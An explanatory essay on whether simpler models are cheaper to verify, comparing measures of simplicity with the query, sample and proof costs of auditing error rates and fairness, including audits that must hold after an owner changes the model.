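# Model simplicity and the cost of verifying that a system behaves acceptably

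## What "simple", "cost" and "acceptable" can mean

Verifying a model means establishing that a statement about its behaviour is true, for example that it errs in fewer than one case in a hundred, or that it never treats two people differently because of their sex. When lives or livelihoods are at stake, many people who work on automated decisions prefer a simple model, such as a few lines of arithmetic, to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr) calls simple models essential for many high-stakes decisions. One reason people prefer a simple model is that they believe it costs less to verify. Whether it does, and how much performance an owner gives up by using it, depend on what "simple" means, how one counts the cost and what exactly one wants to know.

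A hypothetical lender is choosing between two models for deciding on loan applications. One is a scorecard with ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant owns a home or has missed a payment in the past year. Each "yes" adds or subtracts a whole number of points, and the lender approves anyone whose total reaches a cutoff. The other is a neural network that combines 200 fields from the application and the credit file using 50 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An auditor (whoever checks the model, as distinct from the owner, who built or runs it) has to report whether the lender's choice is acceptable. Which model costs less to check?

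The scorecard is much easier to check in some respects. Its ten yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers, so the auditor can print them all and look at every decision the scorecard can produce. The same table for the network would be impossible to print, because it would need about 10⁶⁰ rows even if each of the 200 fields were a plain yes or no. But the scorecard doesn't make it any faster to find out how many approved borrowers fail to repay, because the auditor must wait for the loans to fall due whichever model approved them.

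### Four senses of "simple"

Learning theorists usually measure the simplicity of a model family, or hypothesis class, which is the set of all models that an owner could have produced with a given design. For example, all scorecards that use these ten questions form one family, whatever their points and cutoff. A family's capacity measures how many different labellings of a set of cases it can reproduce, where a labelling assigns "yes" or "no" to every case in the set.

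The classic measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A set of m cases has 2ᵐ possible labellings. If the family contains a model that produces each labelling, it shatters the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose income is above some threshold. With one applicant, a low threshold gives "yes" and a high one gives "no", so the family shatters one point. With two applicants, on incomes of 20,000 and 30,000, no threshold approves the poorer and refuses the richer, so the VC dimension is 1. If the lender instead approves incomes inside an interval, all four labellings of two applicants are possible. With three applicants, no interval includes the lowest and highest incomes but excludes the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

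The lender could also plot income against debt, draw a straight line across the chart and approve everyone on one side. Three points that do not lie on a single line can take all eight labellings, but no four points can take all sixteen. If one of the four lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all three. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of half-planes is therefore 3. In general, the family of rules that compare a weighted sum of d inputs with a cutoff has VC dimension d + 1, so the family of scorecards on ten fixed questions has VC dimension 11.

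| Model family | VC dimension | Labellings of 20 applicants that the family can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on income | 1 | 21 |
| Interval of income | 2 | 211 |
| Half-plane of income and debt | 3 | at most 382 |
| Every possible rule on the 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

These counts matter because a smaller family leaves the auditor fewer possibilities to rule out. If the auditor knows that the lender uses an income threshold, five well-chosen questions about 20 applicants in order of income are enough to infer all 20 decisions, since each answer halves the range in which the threshold can lie. If the lender might be using any rule at all, the decisions on 19 applicants carry no information about the twentieth. An auditor who does not know the family must treat every rule as possible, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder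 to audit?*

VC dimension is hard to estimate for models in practical use, so Godinot and colleagues work with Rademacher complexity, which one can estimate from data. The idea is to see how well the family fits pure noise. Take a data set D of m cases, toss a coin for each case to give it a random label of +1 or −1, find the member of the family that agrees best with the coin tosses, and average over many rounds of tossing:

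$$R(F, D) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{f \in F}\; \frac{s_1 f(x_1) + s_2 f(x_2) + \dots + s_m f(x_m)}{m}\right]$$

Here $F$ is the family, $s_i$ is the coin toss for case $x_i$, and $f(x_i)$ is the model's output, also written as +1 or −1. The "max" picks the best-fitting member, and the $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the coin tosses. The value is 1 for a family that fits every labelling and 0 for a family with only one member, because a fixed model agrees with coin tosses half the time on average. The income thresholds on two applicants fall in between. They match three of the four coin-toss patterns perfectly, for a sum of 2, and reach a sum of 0 at best on the fourth. The average is therefore 1.5, and the complexity is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Unlike VC dimension, which takes no account of the data, Rademacher complexity depends on where the cases lie, though not on their true labels.

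A second, more everyday meaning of "simple" is having a short description, and people often measure its length in parameters. Parameters are a poor unit. Consider a rule with a single adjustable number θ, which approves a case x whenever sin(θx) is positive, and apply it to the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Setting θ = 101π approves the first point and refuses the second, because sin(10.1π) is positive and sin(1.01π) is negative. For any number of such points, some θ produces any given labelling, so this one-parameter family has infinite VC dimension. However, θ needs more digits for each extra point, which makes bits a better unit. If b bits are enough to specify any member of a family, the family has at most 2ᵇ members and cannot shatter more than b points. A short description in bits therefore keeps capacity low, but it does not guarantee that anyone can predict what the model will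 do.

"Simple" can also mean that the model's structure makes it easy to check with a solver, a program that searches for an input that breaks a stated rule or proves that no such input exists. A weighted sum is easy to check. To find the highest total that any applicant could get, the solver sets each input to whichever end of its range gives the higher total, which takes ten steps for ten inputs. In a typical neural network, each unit can be on or off depending on the input, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the solver may have to check a great many of them.

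Finally, a model may be simple in that a person can read it. A loan officer can work out a scorecard decision by hand and tell the applicant which answer would have changed it. Semenova and colleagues list the usual forms: linear models with integer coefficients (scorecards), decision sets, rule lists and decision trees. They also warn that finding the best model of these kinds is generally NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Some of the work the auditor avoids may therefore fall to the owner who builds the model.

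### What a check costs

How much work verification takes depends first on the auditor's access to the model. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's answers, while one with white-box access has its full description, including the weights. A solver or a human reader needs white-box access, but a regulator who tests a company's website from outside usually has only black-box access.

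For a black-box auditor, cost means the number of queries, where a query is one input the auditor chooses and the model's answer to it. Labelled samples are counted separately. Labelling a sample means finding out the right answer, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Some properties can be measured without labels, including the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions. This gap is the standard test case in auditing theory, and Godinot and colleagues chose it partly because it needs no labels.

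Computation is the largest cost when a solver does the verification. If the result is a formal proof, its length matters too, because someone has to store it and a program has to check it. People also spend hours reading the model, writing down precisely what it should do, finding the proof and judging the odd cases. These costs can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A thousand queries may cost a few cents on a public website and be impossible where the owner allows only fifty, and an hour of a specialist's time can cost more than the queries in either case.

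### What "acceptable" can refer to

The auditor also needs a property, which is a statement about the model's behaviour to confirm or refute. The least demanding kind concerns an average, such as "at most 5% of approved borrowers default". A model can satisfy it and still make absurd individual decisions, as long as they are rare.

A stricter auditor asks for the same rate in every subgroup. If we define subgroups by the scorecard's ten questions, with each answer fixed at "yes", fixed at "no" or left open, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them, and most will hold too few borrowers to estimate the rate reliably.

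An even stricter claim covers every input, for instance that no applicant's chances fall merely because their income rises. One counterexample disproves such a claim, and good results prove it only if they cover every possible input, as the scorecard's 1,024 rows do. The same table is less useful for averages. It lists the decision for each set of answers but not how many people give those answers, so an auditor also needs data on who applies to compute the demographic parity gap.

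The last kind of property concerns what happens after the audit. Godinot and colleagues describe it as a game. The owner declares a model family, the auditor sends queries, and the owner may then switch to any other model in the family that gives the same answers to those queries. The answers must match because the auditor could repeat the queries and detect a change. An ordinary audit covers only the model the auditor queried, but a manipulation-proof audit has to bound the gap for every model the owner could switch to. Capacity is directly relevant to this bound because both concern the whole family. It is much less obvious why capacity should matter for an average rate in one fixed model.

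### Where the senses come apart

Low capacity, short descriptions, tractable structure and readability don't always go together, so it matters which one an auditor asks for. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no tests that branch until they end in a leaf, which holds the decision. Each branch reads like a short list of conditions. But an owner who may grow the tree without limit can keep adding tests until every case has its own leaf, with whatever decision the owner likes. The family of such trees therefore shatters any finite set of distinct cases, and its VC dimension is infinite. In measurements by Godinot and colleagues, trees reached the maximum possible capacity on two data sets out of three. Large trees also take too long to read in full. A tree 20 tests deep can have 1,048,576 leaves, and a person who spent ten seconds on each branch would need about 2,900 hours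 to read them all. A solver with white-box access can go through the same leaves in very little time, so a claim about every input may still be easy to check.

A rule with a short description can also be hard to verify. The Collatz rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating the rule from 12 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, while the sequence from 27 climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Computers have confirmed this for all starting numbers up to 2⁷¹, a little over 2 × 10²¹, but nobody has proved it. Weaker statements about the same rule have been proved. In September 2026 Lech Mazur released, on the mathematics website ProofAtlas, a computer-checked proof that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n)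 steps. The rule is equally short in both cases, and the difference in difficulty comes from whether the claim covers all inputs or only a share of them.

Turing machines allow a finer measurement. A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose head moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, a table lists the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, so a machine with five states needs ten entries. The property to check is whether the machine, started on a tape of zeros, ever stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled this for every five-state machine. Removing duplicates left 181,385,789 machines to check, and the longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

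Most of the programs search for a set of tape configurations that includes every configuration the machine can reach, contains none in which it halts, and has no steps leading out of it. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. Thirteen machines could not be settled by these programs and needed individual proofs. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

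The project also illustrates different kinds of cost. An online collaboration took two years to find the proof. The finished proof has 27,274 lines, plus 10,553 that the collaboration wrote for an earlier library. A computer with 13 cores checks it in about 45 minutes. A reader who trusts the proof checker needs to read only the 121 lines that state the theorem and its definitions.

A sixth state adds only two entries to the table, but the method no longer settles every case. About 56 bits, or seven bytes, are enough to specify any one six-state machine. One of these machines, Antihydra, runs forever exactly when a certain claim about a sequence of numbers is true. The sequence starts at 8, and each even x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd x by (3x − 1)/2. The claim is that, at every point in the sequence, the count of odd numbers so far is at most twice the count of even ones. Blanchard and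 colleagues put the probability that Antihydra ever stops at about 10 to the power of minus 224 million. That could satisfy an auditor who accepts overwhelming odds, but one who needs a proof faces a problem that resembles Collatz, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the six-state case as unsolved in November 2026. Running the machines and waiting would not settle the matter either. The newest record-holder among these short programs involves numbers that are physically impossible to write out in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025).

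Proving whether a somewhat larger machine stops can be impossible rather than just hard, at least from a given set of axioms. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 748 states, a table of about two kilobytes, that stops only if ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, contains a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove that this machine runs forever unless ZF is contradictory. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a report of a 192-state machine, found in November 2026 with the help of an OpenAI model, that has the same relation to an alternative set theory called New Foundations.

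The impossibility does not carry over to the lender. The scorecard and the network both finish after a fixed number of steps and take a finite number of different inputs, so a complete table of decisions exists in principle, even when no computer could fill it in. But a short description, on its own, still puts no useful limit on the work of proving a claim about all cases or all future time. Low capacity doesn't limit that work either. Antihydra, a single Turing machine run on a blank tape, is a family of one and so has no capacity, yet no one has proved whether it halts. Some tiny neural networks are similarly hard to explain.

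The lender's auditor therefore needs to ask which kind of simplicity lowers which cost, and for which property, because asking only whether the scorecard costs less to check is too vague to get a useful answer.

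## Measuring how often a fixed model errs

Suppose the lender's auditor wants to know what share of each model's approved borrowers default. The auditor draws a random sample of those borrowers and counts the defaults. The sample needs to be the same size for the ten-question scorecard as for the network with 50 million weights.

To see why, let p be the true default rate, and write 1 for each sampled borrower who defaults and 0 for each who repays. The average of n such values, $\hat{p}$, is the auditor's estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the estimate misses by ε or more:

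$$P\left(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive number t, the count of defaults exceeds its expected value np by at least nε exactly when $e^{t(\text{count} - np)}$ is at least $e^{tn\varepsilon}$. A quantity that is never negative reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the probability of this is at most the average of $e^{t(\text{count} - np)}$ divided by $e^{tn\varepsilon}$. Because the draws are independent, that average is a product of n equal factors, and because each draw's value lies between 0 and 1, each factor is at most $e^{t^2/8}$. The probability is therefore at most $e^{nt^2/8 - tn\varepsilon}$. This bound is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Doubling it covers estimates that are too low as well as too high.

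An auditor who accepts a probability δ of missing by that much can set the bound equal to δ and solve for n:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Measuring the error rate to within five percentage points then requires a sample of 738 borrowers. A margin of one point requires 18,445, and a margin of a tenth of a point requires about 1.84 million.

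This calculation uses only whether the model gets each test right or wrong, so its number of weights, its VC dimension and whether anyone can read it make no difference. Sharper formulas depend on the model only through its error rate. By the usual normal approximation, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 tests if the true rate is near 50% and roughly 400 if it is near 1%. An accurate model therefore needs fewer tests than an inaccurate one, regardless of which is simpler.

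The demographic parity gap takes more queries to estimate because it is the difference between two rates. By the same argument, it requires ln(2/δ)/ε² queries in each group, which is 1,476 per group for a margin of five percentage points and 36,889 for a margin of one.

When an auditor picks queries at random, the number needed does not depend on the model's complexity. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which a model refuses every applicant from one group. The other group has a million equally common types of applicant, and the model may treat each type in any way. An auditor who picks types at random needs 24 queries to estimate the gap in approval rates to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence. An auditor who follows a fixed plan could instead get 500,000 refusals in a row. The model might then refuse everyone, making the gap zero, or approve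 every untested type, making it 50 points. Any single estimate would be off by at least 25 points in one of those cases.

### Failures too rare to sample

When failures should be very rare, the auditor usually hopes to see none. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is slightly below $e^{-np}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than p, the auditor needs enough tests to reduce this probability to 5%, so np has to reach ln 20, or about 3. This takes about 3/p tests without a failure, which is 299 tests for a rate of one in a hundred, three million for one in a million and three billion for one in a billion. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4.7/p tests. If the owner allows only fifty queries and all of them pass, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

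Checking a model's answers often takes more time than running the model. A classifier that answers in a millisecond processes three billion inputs in about 35 days on one processor, but someone or something must also decide whether each answer was right. If a person spends a minute on each answer, checking three million takes 50,000 hours, and checking three billion would occupy 25,000 people for a year.

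Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to software on which lives depend. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, so someone testing one copy can expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel cuts the wait to 114 years.

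Testing a system faster than it runs in use helps only if it makes decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for the same requirement if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second still needs 1.14 million years, because it already runs at that speed. A system that handles one input a day needs 1.32 years, and one that handles one a month needs 16 days. A lending model is closer to these slower systems, because an auditor can replay old applications far faster than new ones arrive.

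Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it on evidence. Requirements of less than one failure in 10⁹ hours or cycles prompted their paper, as Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

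$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t + t_0}$$

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. An observer must already have seen 10⁹ hours without a failure to justify the same odds for another 10⁹ hours.

An observer can be more confident than testing alone allows only by starting with a favourable belief about the program. Simplicity might help support that belief, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs because they leave less room for mistakes and make the result easier to trust. But if the target is a median time to failure of a million hours and there is time to test for only a thousand, the observer must more or less believe in the million hours beforehand. A good record with similar programs doesn't justify that much confidence. If an observer starts with no opinion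 of a development method and it succeeds n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which after ten successes still leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini also knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

Engineers can design the rest of a system so that nobody has to rely on the software having a very low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support a claimed rate of no more than one failure in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

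When a model has few possible inputs, the auditor can check them all instead of estimating an error rate from a sample. The scorecard takes ten yes-or-no answers, so a table of 1,024 rows is enough to check any property that depends only on those answers. A neural network that used the same answers would have an equally short table, so the saving comes from the small number of inputs, not from the model's structure. When there are too many inputs to check individually, certainty about every case requires a proof.

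### From an estimate to a verdict

A regulator usually has to decide whether a model complies with a rule, and an estimate alone doesn't settle that. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur treat the decision as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence would be very unlikely if the presumption were true. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption because it determines who carries the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, the model's owner gains nothing by handing over evidence. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the owner has to provide enough evidence to overturn that presumption.

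Whether an auditor presumes compliance or non-compliance can reverse the verdict on the same data. Suppose a rule caps the error rate at 1%, and the auditor tests 299 cases and accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly abandoning the presumption. An auditor who presumes non-compliance passes the model only if it makes no errors. An auditor who presumes compliance fails it only if it makes seven or more, which a model with an error rate of exactly 1% does about 3% of the time. A model that makes one to six errors therefore passes only if the auditor presumes compliance.

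Each presumption also leads to wrong verdicts. A model that errs in 2% of cases, twice the limit, passes the lenient audit about 60% of the time. A model that errs in 0.5% of cases, half the limit, fails the strict audit 78% of the time. Running more tests makes both mistakes less common, but simplifying the model does not.

The auditor can run fewer tests by looking at the results as they come in. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) applies this approach to fairness rules, with the auditor revealing one case at a time and stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient. In the classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the auditor calculates how many times more likely each result is under one hypothesis than under the other, and multiplies these ratios together. Suppose the auditor wants to tell a 1% error rate from a 5% one,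 with a 5% chance of error either way. Each failure multiplies the product by 5, each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, and the auditor stops when it reaches 19 (favoring the 5% rate) or 1/19 (favoring the 1% rate). A run of 72 passes is enough to stop, and so are two failures in the first eight cases. This method saves the most tests when the model's error rate is far from the limit on either side.

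Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits undermine these guarantees. If an auditor runs twenty independent tests on a fully compliant model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An auditor who lists the properties in advance can correct for this without doubling the sample. Replacing δ with δ/20 in Hoeffding's formula raises the required sample size for a five-point margin from 738 to 1,337, and the auditor can estimate all twenty rates from that one sample.

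### When knowing the family saves queries

Unlike random sampling, the halving search for an income threshold uses what the auditor knows about the model. Once the search finds the threshold, the auditor can calculate the approval rate from data on incomes. Yan and Zhang extended this idea to linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of d features with a cutoff. They assume that the features in each group follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that the auditor knows.

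The auditor first rescales the features so that the average applicant sits at the origin and every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the others. In these coordinates the share of approvals depends only on the distance r from the origin to the decision boundary, and on which side the origin lies. If the model approves the average applicant, the share is Φ(r), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function; otherwise it is 1 − Φ(r). The auditor can find r from the points where the boundary crosses the axes. If it crosses the axis of feature i at mᵢ, then

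$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/m_1^2 + \dots + 1/m_d^2}}$$

Suppose the lender uses only income and debt and approves the average applicant. It approves applicants with average debt until income falls 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and applicants with average income until debt rises 2 standard deviations above the mean. Then r = 1/√(1/2.25 + 1/4) = 1.2, so the auditor can calculate, without sampling applicants at random, that the lender approves Φ(1.2), or 88.5%, of this population.

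Yan and Zhang's procedure begins with one query at the origin. It then makes 2d queries at a moderate distance along each axis, in both directions, to find out whether the boundary is so far away that the share must be almost 0 or 1. Another 2d queries, at a much larger distance β, identify the features whose crossing points are near enough to matter. A binary search along each of those axes finds the crossing to within ε. The total is at most about

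$$1 + 4d + d\log_2\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \beta = 2d^{5/2}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{3/4}\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/2}$$

For 20 features and ε = 0.01, β is about 112,000 and log₂(β/ε) is about 23.4, so the total is 1 + 80 + 468, or about 550 queries. For 1,000 features, the logarithm rises to 37.5 and the total to about 41,500 queries.

| Margin ε | Random sampling (95% confidence) | Binary search, 20 features | Binary search, 1,000 features |
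|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | about 470 | about 37,600 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | about 550 | about 41,500 |
| 0.001 | about 1,844,000 | about 660 | about 47,000 |

These query counts are for the approval rate in one population, so measuring a parity gap takes two searches. At a one-point margin of error, binary search uses fewer queries than random sampling for models with up to about 475 features. At a tenth of a point, it uses far fewer even with 1,000 features. A linear model with fewer features therefore takes fewer queries to audit, but the reduction is modest unless the auditor needs high precision.

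Yan and Zhang put the number of queries at about min(d, 1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors, if the auditor uses whichever method needs fewer, and they proved that no auditor can do fundamentally better in this setting. The logarithmic factors can change which method needs fewer queries. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.01, d is only a tenth of 1/ε², but binary search still needs more queries than the other method because it uses about 41 per feature.

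At a distance of β = 112,000, the auditor would have to ask about an applicant whose income is 112,000 standard deviations from the average, and most application forms would reject that entry. The result also doesn't cover the lender's scorecard, because answers to yes-or-no questions don't follow a bell curve. An auditor with white-box access can get r from a linear model's weights and cutoff without any queries.

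For more flexible families, the advantage over random sampling can disappear. Yan and Zhang showed this for any family with a VC dimension d of at least 1,600 and any margin ε up to 1/40. If the auditor makes fewer queries than a constant multiple of min(d, 1/ε²), there is some population and some model in the family for which the estimate misses by more than ε with probability above one in eight. Once d is well above 1/ε², random sampling is therefore close to the best possible method for the hardest cases, which are sets that the family shatters. On these sets, the auditor can only sample inputs and average the results. However high the family's capacity, estimating an average never requires more queries than random sampling does.

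The saving in queries also applies only to properties of the inputs and the decisions, such as approval rates. Yan and Zhang left open how to save queries when a property also depends on the true outcome. Measuring the default rate therefore still requires the 738 or 18,445 labelled cases, even for the scorecard.

### Estimators that do without the family

Owners often keep a model's design secret, and some newer methods try to use fewer queries without knowing the design. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) breaks the model's decisions down into simple patterns. The method codes each yes as +1 and each no as −1. Multiplying the answers to any subset of the questions gives a pattern of +1s and −1s, and every possible decision rule is a weighted sum of these patterns. The weights for a given model are its Fourier coefficients.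 Ten questions have 1,024 subsets and so 1,024 coefficients, whose squares add up to 1.

The auditor searches for the large coefficients by elimination. All the coefficients start in one bucket with a total weight of 1. The auditor splits the bucket into the subsets that include the first question and those that don't, estimates each half's weight from queries, drops any half below a threshold, and repeats this for the remaining buckets with the next question. Since the weights sum to 1, a threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 buckets after any round, however many subsets there are.

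Some properties, such as robustness, follow directly from these coefficients. Robustness here means how often a decision changes when each answer has a small chance of flipping. If every answer flips with probability 10% and all combinations of answers are equally common, a rule that depends on the answer to a single question changes its decision 10% of the time. A rule that multiplies all ten answers together changes its decision about 45% of the time, although its description is equally short.

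Ajarra and colleagues derived a bound on the number of samples needed to estimate robustness and a version of individual fairness that compares similar people. The bound grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for random sampling. It also contains a factor that depends on which coefficients the algorithm finds, so the reduction varies from model to model. For the demographic parity gap, their bound grows like 1/ε², as it does for random sampling.

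The method estimated the parity gap more accurately than uniform sampling in all nine combinations of three data sets (criminal reoffending, student performance and drug use) and three models (logistic regression, a small neural network and a random forest). For logistic regression, its average error on the reoffending data was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for uniform sampling. On the drug data, the errors were 0.220 and 0.254, both too large to be useful.

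The comparison probably overstates the Fourier method's advantage. At one setting of the robustness test, with 1,000 samples, uniform sampling had an average error of 0.333, compared with 0.078 for the Fourier auditor. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from 1,000 independent draws from the right population is off by more than 0.043 at most 5% of the time. Chance can't explain an average error about eight times that size over ten runs, so the uniform sampling baseline must have had a systematic fault, such as drawing inputs from a different population. Several entries for the parity gap are also identical on two different data sets.

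An auditor can also build a copy of the hidden model and measure the copy instead, but small copying errors can cause a large error in the parity gap when one group is small. Ajarra and colleagues proved that this error can be as large as the share of cases the copy gets wrong, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If the copy is wrong in 1% of cases and the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, the measured gap may be off by up to 20 percentage points.

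*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies a related idea to large language models. The stand-ins are small neural text classifiers, and the auditor keeps every one whose scores match the language model's on all the examples queried so far. The lowest and highest bias among them give a range for the language model's bias, which narrows as the auditor makes more queries. If none of the stand-ins tracks the language model on the examples not yet queried, the range can become narrow and still exclude the true value.

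### Where the guarantee stops

Random testing is unaffected by the model's complexity only while the model stays fixed, the tests are drawn from the population that matters, the answers are honest, and the property being measured is an average.

Even well-meant repairs break the first premise, that the model stays fixed. Once the owner fixes a fault, the earlier tests describe a program that no longer exists, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make the program worse by an unlimited amount. In one command-and-control system they analysed, total testing time had reached 22 times the estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure and 70 times by the 130th, because each remaining fault was harder to find. An owner who changes the model strategically is a greater problem, and the model family's capacity then starts to matter. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026)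 proves that, under its stronger definition of auditability, every finite family is auditable and families with infinite VC dimension are not. Yan and Zhang also study a guarantee that survives such changes.

A measured error rate can become wrong when the population changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model errs for 1% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed applicants. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, the overall error rate is 1.45%. If half are, it is 5.5%. More tests on the old population would only measure the 1.45% more precisely. Methods that need the full input distribution, like Yan and Zhang's binary search, also give a wrong answer if the auditor has the wrong distribution.

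Random testing fails at any sample size if the model's owner answers dishonestly. Godinot's *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box* studies owners who serve one model to their users and give altered answers on the audit set. The auditor then accurately measures the altered answers instead of the model that users get. To catch the owner, the auditor needs evidence of whether the audited model is the one in use, or prior knowledge of what honest answers would look like.

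Finally, an average error rate can hide rare failures and differences between groups. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a random sample of 18,445 inputs has about a 0.002% chance of including such an input. If the auditor wants fair treatment across many groups, the number of queries needed can depend on complexity even when the model is fixed and its owner is honest. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed to learn the comparisons between groups, and this bound grows with the complexity of the set of comparisons.

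## Models that can change after the audit

An auditor who measures a lender's model in March knows nothing for certain about the model the lender installs in April. Yan and Zhang asked how many queries an auditor needs to rule out a harmful change in advance. That number depends heavily on the capacity of the model family, unlike the number of queries needed only to measure the current model.

In a manipulation-proof audit, the owner may later switch to any model in the declared family that repeats the audited answers. The models that agree with every answer so far make up the version space. Its spread is the largest parity gap in the version space minus the smallest. Once the spread is at most 2ε, an auditor who reports the midpoint between those two gaps is within ε of the true gap, whichever of these models the owner ends up using.

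Suppose there are twenty applicants, the ten poorest belong to group A and the ten richest to group B, and the lender has declared that it approves everyone above some income. It can approve anywhere from none to all twenty, starting with the richest, so there are 21 possible sets of decisions. Approving nobody or everybody gives no gap, while approving exactly the ten richest gives a gap of 100 percentage points, so the spread starts at 100. If the sixth-richest applicant gets a loan and the eighth-richest doesn't, the lender must be approving six or seven people, which gives a gap of 60 or 70 points. An auditor who reports 65 is then off by at most 5, even if the lender later moves its threshold, as long as those two decisions stay the same.

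Four queries are always enough for that precision, one fewer than it takes to learn all twenty decisions. If the two groups alternated in order of income, every threshold would give a gap of 0 or 10 points, and the auditor could report a gap of 5 points without making any queries. The number of queries needed therefore depends on how the groups are distributed as well as on the model family.

Yan and Zhang define the cost of a version space V recursively:

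$$\text{Cost}(V) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the spread of } V \text{ is at most } 2\varepsilon \\ 1 + \min_x \max_y \text{Cost}(V[x,y]) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here V[x,y] is the set of models in V that answer y to query x. The auditor picks the query x that minimizes the number of queries still needed after the least helpful answer y. An auditor who follows this recursion needs at most Cost(F) queries for a family F, and no deterministic auditor can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer.

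Any fixed plan whose estimate is always within ε also protects against switching. If the owner switches to a model that gives the same answers to the audit's queries, the plan would have asked that model the same queries and produced the same estimate, so the estimate must be within ε for both models. Yan and Zhang's binary search for linear models is such a plan. It takes roughly 550 queries for 20 features and a one-point margin, and its estimate stays accurate after any switch to another linear model that gives the same answers, provided that the features follow the bell-shaped distribution it assumes.

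### The price of covering every switch

Random sampling doesn't automatically give this protection. It is very likely to be accurate if the owner fixed the model before the draw, but an owner who has seen the queries can look for a model that behaves differently on all other inputs.

In the earlier example, the lender could treat each of a million types of applicant in any way, and 24 random queries were enough to measure the gap to within 25 points. The same number would be enough for a billion types. But after the audit the lender can still change its decisions on the other 999,976 types, so the spread is almost 100 points. With n types and q queries, the spread is (n − q)/n. Guaranteeing an error of at most 25 points means reducing the spread to 50 points, which takes n/2 queries, or 500,000 here. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point takes 980,000.

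For smaller families, a larger random sample can cover every switch. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a miss to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ for one fixed model. With |F| models in the family, the chance that the sample is misleading about at least one of them is at most |F| times as large. To keep this below δ, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(2|F|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

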